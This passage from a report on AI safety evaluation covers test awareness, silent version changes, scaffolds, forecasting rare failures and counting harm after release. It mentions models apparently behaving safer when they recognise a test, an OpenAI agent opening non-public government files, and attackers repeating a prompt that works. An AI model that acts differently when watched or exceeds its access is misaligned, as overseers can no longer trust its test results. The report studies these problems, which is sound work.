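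Awareness of being tested probably makes some models look safer in some alignment tests, but no one can yet give a general figure for the effect. A developer therefore shouldn't multiply a benchmark's failure rate by a fixed factor because the model recognised the benchmark. But it should give little weight to a pass on a test that the model can easily recognise and has a reason to pass.

### Whether customers get the version that testers examined

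Even a model that cannot tell when it is being tested can behave differently in use if the company has changed it. Companies can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions, adjust a filter or send some requests to a cheaper model, all under the same name.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reports an audit of public documents from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation to the system that customers use. An outsider would need the evaluation to name the model version, the live service to show the same kind of version label, and the provider to explain which changes lead to a new evaluation.

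The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems:

- One examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals could misjudge.
- Another compared DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, across different access points.
- A third compared languages within a single service.
- The last repeated prompts over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

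Behaviour varied with the type of response, the access point, the language and the date. Without version information, the researchers couldn't determine whether the model, its instructions, a filter or something else caused the differences.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar result with nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names a fixed version that it tested, and none lets outsiders confirm that the live service runs the tested version. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while programmers request versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't link the two. One person did the scoring from public information, and a second checked the evidence.

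A single model name can cover many versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. If the pharmacy chain had tested "deepseek-chat" only once, at the start, its customers would soon have been using a different version from the one it tested.

The same version can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to GPT-5 by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. This difference matters, because a filter alone raised two Mistral models from Fair to Good in MLCommons' tests.

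*The name is not the model*, a forum post, describes one model reached through two services. About one in ten refusals through one service cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged instructions, while none did through the other. The model may have invented the rule, or the service may have added it without showing it, and a customer can't tell which.

These audits show that outsiders have to trust a company's assurance that the version it releases is as safe as the one it tested. They don't show that released versions are less safe, since an update may fix a fault and the company may have tested it privately. Trusting that assurance will become harder if models keep learning after release. A coding assistant that learned from its users each day, for example, would change slightly from one day to the next. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety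 Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses this prospect.

### The same added instructions in three models

A company that builds a product on a model usually adds its own scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and screens around the model. If a given scaffold made every model safer by the same amount, the company could adjust the model's test score by that amount.

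Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write behaviour in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

To see whether the effect of S depends on M, they gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to three models under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set made the model a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to ask clarifying questions, to propose a plan before answering, or to help the user check the answer, for example by stating its assumptions. Two people who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how well the model helped the user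 check the answer. The table gives average scores on the 12 prompts that left out important details.

| Model | Plain chatbot | With checking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The checking instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum and did not change GPT-4o's. Llama scored lower with them, but the variation in its scores across the four sets of instructions could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Each average is based on only 12 transcripts.

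GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions, even though one set explicitly asked for help with checking. This result is odd enough to need replication. In a separate illustrative example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, GPT-4o does follow that instruction, listing its assumptions and ways to verify its advice about a blood-pressure medicine. The study also scored help with checking, which is not a direct measure of harm, because a customer may ignore a list of assumptions and a correct answer is harmless without one.

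Claude's result alone shows that a few lines of instructions can greatly change behaviour that matters to users. If the effect also differs between models, a scaffold can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose model A gives dangerous answers to 4% of dose questions without the chain's instructions and 1% with them, while model B gives them to 2% either way. B would rank as safer in a benchmark of the bare models, but the chain's customers would be safer with A.

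### Evidence that could settle the question

Companies could start by publishing version identifiers that outsiders can check. Abraham and Bucknall found a working example at Replicate, a hosting company that labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes when they change. An identifier for the whole product would have to cover the instructions and filters as well as the model.

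Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for responding to changes. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to components such as instructions, filters or tools would be recorded in a public log. Their thresholds are only illustrative. As with AILuminate, some test prompts would have to stay hidden.

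Identifiers show that something has changed, but not whether it matters. For that, someone has to repeat the same test on the live service. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of drift between versions t and t + 1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for a request x, such as answering, declining or passing the customer to a person. Suppose the pharmacy chain sends 1,000 fixed questions to its help line before and after an update. The new version answers 18 questions that the old one passed to a pharmacist, and passes on 12 that the old one answered. The total passed on falls by only 6, but 30 outcomes changed, so D is 3%, and the chain knows which questions to read. The chain should also run the old version twice, because a model's answers vary by chance. If 25 outcomes differ between the two runs of the old version, the update probably changed little. D doesn't detect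 changes within an answer, such as a different dose, so a pharmacist would still have to check the content.

Outsiders may not have permission to run such tests. Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

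Measuring the effect of awareness requires a matched comparison of test and use. The chain could give the model real questions about doses, each first in the customer's own words and then again with an added line saying that the question is part of an evaluation. The medical facts would be identical, and a pharmacist could grade the answers without knowing which version each came from. A third version, rewritten as an exam question, would show how much the format matters. The chain could then compare the first version's failure rate with the rate on the live help line to find any remaining difference between the tested system and the real one. OpenAI did something close to this last step when it had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations.

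The main obstacle is the number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with separate questions for each version, the chain needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per version. If the model fails 1% of the time when told that it is in a test and 2% otherwise, that is about 2,300 questions, which a pharmacist could grade in a few weeks. If the rates are 10 and 20 per 100,000, it is about 235,000.

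## Whether rare failures can be forecast from small samples

Many grave failures should be far rarer than 10 or 20 in 100,000, so even a test of 235,000 questions may not produce one. Some researchers conclude that a developer can learn nothing about such failures from a small test beyond the upper bound on their rate that a test with no failures provides. Others reply that a test can also measure how close the model came to failing, and that the closest calls follow a pattern regular enough to extrapolate from. Engineers use the same idea when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from 30 years of river levels.

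### More information than pass or fail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, bases its forecasts on elicitation probability, which is how often a fixed prompt would draw the unwanted behaviour if a tester sampled the model repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses two harmful requests in a test, but would comply with the first once in 100 attempts and with the second once in a billion. A pass/fail score treats the two requests alike, although the first is 10 million times as likely to cause a failure in use.

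A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if the request is repeated many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test in which researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Grading errors may account for part of these increases, since one answer wrongly marked as compliant among 10,000 is enough to count a request as a failure.

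Drawing thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This method can detect a one-in-a-million chance without a million attempts, but it misses every other sentence that would give away the same information.

### Extending a straight line

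Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The conversion is useful because the score has no upper limit, whereas a straight line drawn through the probabilities would soon rise above 1, their maximum.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

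log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its position and spread. When ψ is large, this is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family and not one of the other two. Jones and colleagues support that choice with a loose analogy to the way models improve with training, so the case for it depends mostly on how well the forecasts work.

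To forecast, let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, and

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The matching probability is p = exp(−exp(−Q)). The solution printed in the paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method and gives the solution with the plus sign.

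Suppose a test of several thousand prompts shows that the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p (in base 10) falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the score follows a straight line, −log p falls by the same proportion each time the share of prompts becomes ten times smaller.

| Riskiest share of prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability | Source |
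|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 0.01% | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 0.001% | 1.78 | About 1 in 60, or 1.7% | Forecast |

With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%. Forecasts made with that sign would have been useless, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line:

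- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. In the example, it is about 1.7% for 100,000 prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. To find it, they look for the n at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would succeed more than 10% of the time.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In the example, it is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 73% for a million.

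The same model would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing even once in an ordinary pass/fail test of 1,000 prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts seeking harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training. For comparison, they also forecast the risk with a log-normal fit, which extrapolates from all the scores rather than only the highest ten.

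The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The line did better partly because it excludes ordinary prompts, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Forecasts from larger test sets were better. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

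Results were similar for the other two quantities. For behaviour frequency, the average error was about 6-fold with 1,000 test prompts, while the log-normal fit was wrong by about 10,000-fold. For aggregate risk, the average error was about 20-fold, compared with about 300-fold for the log-normal fit.

In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, without choosing a sentence in advance. The average error in the worst-query risk was only about 1.5-fold. However, they left out substances for which a prompt had already succeeded at least half the time, and they measured each probability from only 100 to 500 answers. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

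Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget find the single most effective attack prompt. The tester could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Forecasts this rough are more useful for spotting large differences than for setting a precise limit.

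### Why the line can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were worse for prompts written by real users. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

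Their mathematical analysis explains how the same method can be too high in one study and too low in another. The forecast error has three main sources:

- Chance affects which prompts the test happens to include. When the true tail is straight, the usual way of fitting the line tends to make the forecast slightly too high.
- The true tail may be curved, which can push the forecast either way.
- The test may lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. This makes the forecast too low, sometimes by a huge factor.

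Jones and colleagues used one model with one set of instructions to generate all the prompts for each substance, so the prompts were probably much alike. Real traffic comes from students, novelists, teenagers and a few determined criminals, and a line fitted to prompts from the other groups contains no information about the criminals.

Even without a missing group, a forecast from ten scores is fragile. In the worked example, if the elicitation probability for the riskiest 0.1% of prompts were about three times higher or lower than measured, the forecast for the riskiest 0.001% could fall between 0.3% and 6.4% instead of being 1.7%.

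Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold in a simple simulated world with traps. The worst-case risk also fell. The idea is promising, but the training prompts have to include the rare kinds of prompt, so it offers little protection against a kind that nobody has thought of.

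### Taking more samples where the risk is

A developer who knows where failures are likely can test there more heavily. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into slices, samples each slice separately, and weights each slice's results by its share of the traffic.

Suppose 1% of the questions to the pharmacy chain's help line concern young children, and the model gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 of these and to none of the rest. The true rate is then 10 dangerous answers per million questions. A uniform sample of 100,000 questions would include about 1,000 concerning young children and produce one dangerous answer on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

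If the chain instead draws 50,000 questions from the slice about children, it can expect about 50 failures, a rate of 0.1% within the slice. Multiplying that rate by the slice's 1% share of all questions gives 10 failures per million. With 50 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 13 per million, while a single failure in the uniform sample would give an interval from about 0.3 to 56 per million.

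That narrow interval assumes that the other 99% of questions carry no risk. Suppose the chain identifies the slice with software that searches for words such as "baby" and "toddler". If the father asks about a fever without mentioning that the patient is four, his question would fall in the other 99%. If 1 in 100,000 questions there gets a dangerous answer, the true total is about 20 per million, twice the estimate. The chain could use its other 50,000 draws on those questions and still have about a 61% chance of finding no failures. Finding none would only show that the rate among those questions was below about 60 per million, which is six times the chain's estimate for all questions.

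The weights can also be wrong. If questions about children make up 2% of traffic in winter instead of 1%, the estimate will be half what it should be, no matter how many questions the chain tests.

Deployment simulation uses random samples, which miss very rare failures, so Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for future versions. The example suggests that this would work well for known risks that software can recognise, but poorly for the unexpected failures that random replay is meant to find.

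### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. The tester makes a less safe copy of the model, for example by adjusting its internal activity, and samples from the copy. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the real model was to give the same answer:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(answer from the real model) / P(answer from the copy)]

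Here k is the number of samples, and the sum covers only the failures. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the copy gives it once in 100. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the answer appears about ten times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million.

With this method, *Estimating Tail Risks* matches the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimates probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also gives some estimates below one in a billion, but its direct checks used 10,000 samples per prompt, far too few to test estimates that low.

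Forecasting rare failures from small samples is older than language models, but researchers have since applied it to them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two approaches on small models. One searched for inputs that produce a rare output, then corrected for how much more often the search produced them than ordinary sampling would. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. The search did better of the two, which is a little disappointing for the Center's aim because it relies on finding such inputs.

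A later study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. It identifies a possible source of bias in one extrapolation method. The method splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, but it only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

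Importance sampling can fail badly when the less safe copy it samples from misbehaves differently from the real model. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gives the example of a model that insults its users. The real model calls someone a numbskull once in a million conversations and a buffoon once in 100,000. The copy says "numbskull" all the time and almost never says "buffoon". A tester who samples from the copy would put the rate of insults at about one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

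*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose the copy says "buffoon" once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1,000 samples would almost never include the word. If it did, that one answer would have a weight of 100, and the estimated failure rate would jump to 10%. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but nearly every test underestimates the rate, and the tester cannot tell this from the result.

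*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a standard precaution, mixing samples from the original distribution with samples from the riskier one. If half come from each, no weight can exceed 2, so the estimate can't jump to 10%. The tester would still need about 100,000 samples from the real model to see one "buffoon".

Pernice and Aranguri estimate failure rates without weights. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions, measure the failure rate in the blends that fail often, and extend the trend to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to tell which harmful requests the model would sometimes comply with. This is easier than estimating each rate accurately, and the commenter's objection also applies to this method.

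Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide a stricter check. They compare a model before and after safety training, undo the training's changes until failures become common, and extrapolate back to the trained model's failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled responses. Their results also support the worry about under-coverage. Importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer code that could fail in several.

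All of these methods except ordinary sampling from the real model need access that an outsider usually lacks, such as the model's weights or its word probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the real model, without using a less safe copy. The method still needs access to the model's internal activity, which it uses to find half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and it devotes more samples to finishing those.

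### Attackers and new abilities

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. They think their forecasts could extend to billions of prompts, but they haven't tested this.

The forecast of aggregate risk assumes one answer to each randomly drawn prompt. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their prompts and learn from failure. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 prompts succeeds 1.7% of the time. An attacker who finds that prompt and sends it 100 times has about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If they post it on a forum, its share of traffic could rise far above 0.001% within a day, and the forecast would then be much too low.

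New abilities are a problem for these forecasts, as they are for replays of old conversations. An assistant that can't send payments has no elicitation probability for sending one to a fraudster, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from. A developer would need to write new test prompts for that ability and guess how often people will use it.

### Checking forecasts against live counts

Current evidence suggests that researchers can use a small sample to forecast how often one known kind of rare failure will occur, often to within a factor of ten, when the prompts are fairly uniform. There is much less reason to trust forecasts for mixed traffic, and none of these methods can rule out kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of generated prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum checked theirs against other saved prompts.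 A better test would compare forecasts with failure counts from a live service, as OpenAI did for more common failures.

Suppose a developer forecasts before release that some behaviour will occur 20 times in the first 100 million conversations. If the forecast is right, the count would usually fall between 12 and 29 by chance. Finding 200 cases would show that the forecast was far too low. To count the cases, the developer could run a grader over all the conversations and have people read the ones it flags. If the grader raised one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, they would have about 10,000 to read. The count would leave out any cases the grader missed.

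Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could also keep measuring elicitation probabilities on live prompts. It could then refit the line as traffic changes and get some warning if the highest values began to climb.

The developer should publish forecasts for many behaviours at several levels of rarity, to show how quickly the errors grow as failures become rarer. If forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2 for failures that occur once in 100,000 conversations, 5 for once in a million and 12 for once in 10 million, the same trend would put the error at a factor of about 80 for once in a billion. These forecasts would have to be of milder failures, so their accuracy would support a forecast of a grave failure only if the grave failure arises in the same way, when the model happens to answer badly a prompt like those in the test.

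## Whether harm after release can be counted

A count from a live service can check a forecast only if the count is roughly right. The pharmacy chain can count its conversations exactly, and a pharmacist can read a sample of the answers. But most injuries would happen at home, hours or days later, to customers who may never connect them with the help line.

Rao and colleagues collected views on monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. The resulting report divides monitoring into six kinds, according to what a company checks:

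- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service runs reliably
- how people interact with the system
- whether attackers can misuse it
- whether it complies with laws and other rules
- what wider effects it has on people

A company can check a system's reliability from its own servers. Rao and colleagues found the widest range of obstacles in monitoring how people interact with a system. Those interactions are also where a wrong answer about a dose can lead to an injury.

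### Behaviour in usage logs

A company can run a classifier, a model that labels text, over its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.3 million people a week.

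OpenAI had also just updated GPT-5 and estimated how much less often the new version's responses fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The table compares that estimate with the improvement on OpenAI's own tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad responses, hard tests | Fall in bad responses, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
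| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests and real traffic gave similar results for suicide and self-harm. For the other two subjects, the update looked better in the tests than in real use. After the update, 35% of the bad responses about psychosis or mania remained in real traffic, compared with 11% in the tests. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests for these two subjects, like its Challenging Prompts, around cases that its existing models handled badly, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. If an old model failed some of those cases partly by chance, a new model will do better on them even if it is no safer.

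OpenAI published only the relative fall in bad responses in real traffic. A fall of 65% could take their share from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and an outsider can't tell which. The prevalence figures are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot when the behaviour is so rare, and that its classifiers have to accept some false alarms. Graders have the same problem with rare failures in benchmarks. Even clinicians judging the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

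More importantly, these figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone already planning suicide may have opened ChatGPT because of it, and the conversation may have done them good.

Anthropic analyses conversations with a tool called Clio, which protects privacy by reporting aggregate patterns instead of individual chats. Rao and colleagues cite several limits that Clio's makers acknowledge. The tool can't determine what a user intended, the patterns it finds may not hold for other companies' systems, and chat data can't directly show the full effects on society. More detailed results also make it easier to identify someone. The pharmacy chain could safely publish that 5% of its conversations concern children's doses, but a figure for one rare disease in one town might identify a single family.

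Logs also cover only the developer's own services. A developer that sells access to its model often doesn't know how customers use it unless those customers monitor that use and share what they find. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where the developer has no logs.

### Incidents that somebody noticed

Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

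The way each database collects reports affects its totals. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named people sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its contents depend heavily on what a small group reads. The OECD's software groups news articles over four days, so an article that appears a week later may enter the database as a new incident.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's database had 77 matches for 2025, but only three cases, with four instances of harm, remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one of them OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs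 of suicidal thinking. A company that publishes such an estimate can therefore look far more dangerous than one that does not.

A harm has to pass six steps to enter a database. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each step passed it, the database would contain 1 in 64 harms. If the share passing each step rose to 60%, it would contain about 1 in 21, and the number of entries would roughly triple with no change in harm.

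Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers pass these steps most easily, while slow harms to people with little money or influence often fail several. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that people don't always know where to report a model's bad behaviour. Pop-up surveys of users are also biased, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

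A company can also fail to notice an incident that its own system caused. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and OpenAI learned of this only in August. A count of OpenAI's incidents made in July would have left it out. Incident counts include only detected incidents, so a company that improves its detection will seem to have more incidents.

Statisticians can correct for delays in discovering incidents if they know the usual pattern of delay. If only 40% of past incidents became known within two months, 10 incidents known after two months suggest a final total of about 25. This correction covers only incidents that somebody eventually finds.

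Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from every list. Suppose one database has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 20 appear in both. The first database contains 20 of the second's 30, or two thirds. If it contains two thirds of all incidents, there were 60, of which 10 appear in neither database. The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. The two AI databases probably share many news sources, so the true total would be higher than 60.

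### Asking people

Surveys can reach people whose experiences never appear in a company's logs or in the news. So far they have mostly estimated how widely people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. In another survey, from the spring of 2025, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, but 12% did so specifically for emotional support. A survey's result can therefore depend heavily on which use it measures.

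Another way to count harm is to survey users about what happened next. Suppose the pharmacy chain phones 2,000 customers, each one week after they asked about a dose. If 1% of customers took a wrong dose, the sample would include about 20 of them, enough for a rough estimate of how many people act on bad answers. If 1 in 100,000 suffered a serious injury, the sample would almost certainly include none. Customers in hospital would also be less likely to answer, and those who never realised that the dose was wrong couldn't report it.

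Surveys work best for common harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, which they think are now common enough to measure across a whole population. Outsiders can also sample conversations with users' permission, as WildChat's makers did.

### More harm or more use

A rising count of reports of harm can reflect more use, more harm per use or more reporting. If reports double while use quadruples, harm per use has halved, provided that people report the same share of harms as before. If the share reported also halved, perhaps because newspapers lost interest, harm per use hasn't changed.

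Mengesha and colleagues try to separate changes in harm from changes in use. They start with a precise question, specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period. They then estimate the total harm and the total exposure in two periods and compare how fast each grew. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if both rise. When the plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree on one, they give no estimate.

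In the main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
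| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

By these figures, which rest on weak assumptions, chatbots became much safer per conversation while the number of bad conversations grew. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations by applying OpenAI's 0.15% figure from October 2025 to every chatbot in both years. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations, which were 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, so the estimate of 4 million bad conversations is probably much too high.

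The same estimate of use also goes into both the harm and the exposure, so it largely cancels out when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% is OpenAI's test results, averaged over the year and weighted by monthly use. If chatbots had had half as many users throughout both years, the result would be identical. The calculation therefore provides no independent count to check the tests against. A fall is still plausible, because OpenAI reported a similar improvement in real traffic after its October update.

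Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. They found a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating, a 10% chance that it was escalating, and a 32% chance that it was too flat to classify.

The number of attempts at deliberate misuse is hard to estimate even roughly, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether attackers who use AI were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. In records kept by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to chance and to changes in who sent Verizon data. None of the sources they found recorded how many breaches in the sector involved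 AI, so they left the trend unclassified.

An agent's incident rate can rise or fall depending on whether incidents are counted per task or per action. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks of 20 actions each and causes 2 incidents. A year later, it carries out 1,000 tasks of 200 actions each and causes 10. Incidents per task have risen fivefold, but incidents per action have halved. A customer who hands over whole tasks would care more about the first rate, while an engineer who wants to know whether the agent's actions have become safer would look at the second.

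### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of injuries among the chain's customers would not show how many the help line caused, because some customers might have been injured without it. Suppose 100,000 customers ask about a dose and 25 are later injured by a wrong dose. If 20 of them would have made the same mistake with only the leaflet in the packet, the help line added 5 injuries. If 30 customers would have been injured without the help line, it prevented 5, although an incident database could still list all 25. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis has to subtract the harm that a system prevents.

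To estimate what would have happened without the help line, the chain could open it to a random half of its customers and compare injuries in the two groups. If the help line doubled injuries from 20 to 40 per 100,000, the chain would need about 120,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about six months at 500,000 dose questions a year. If the help line raised injuries from 20 to 25, the chain would need about 1.4 million customers in each group, which would take more than five years.

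Harm is hardest to count when it is spread thinly. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance that someone makes a bad financial decision from 10% to 10.1%. If 10 million people use it, it causes 10,000 bad decisions on top of the roughly one million that people would have made anyway. No user could show that their decision was one of the extra 10,000, so an incident database would contain none of them. Rao and colleagues report that researchers who study incidents are also concerned about harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

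### A fault that users liked

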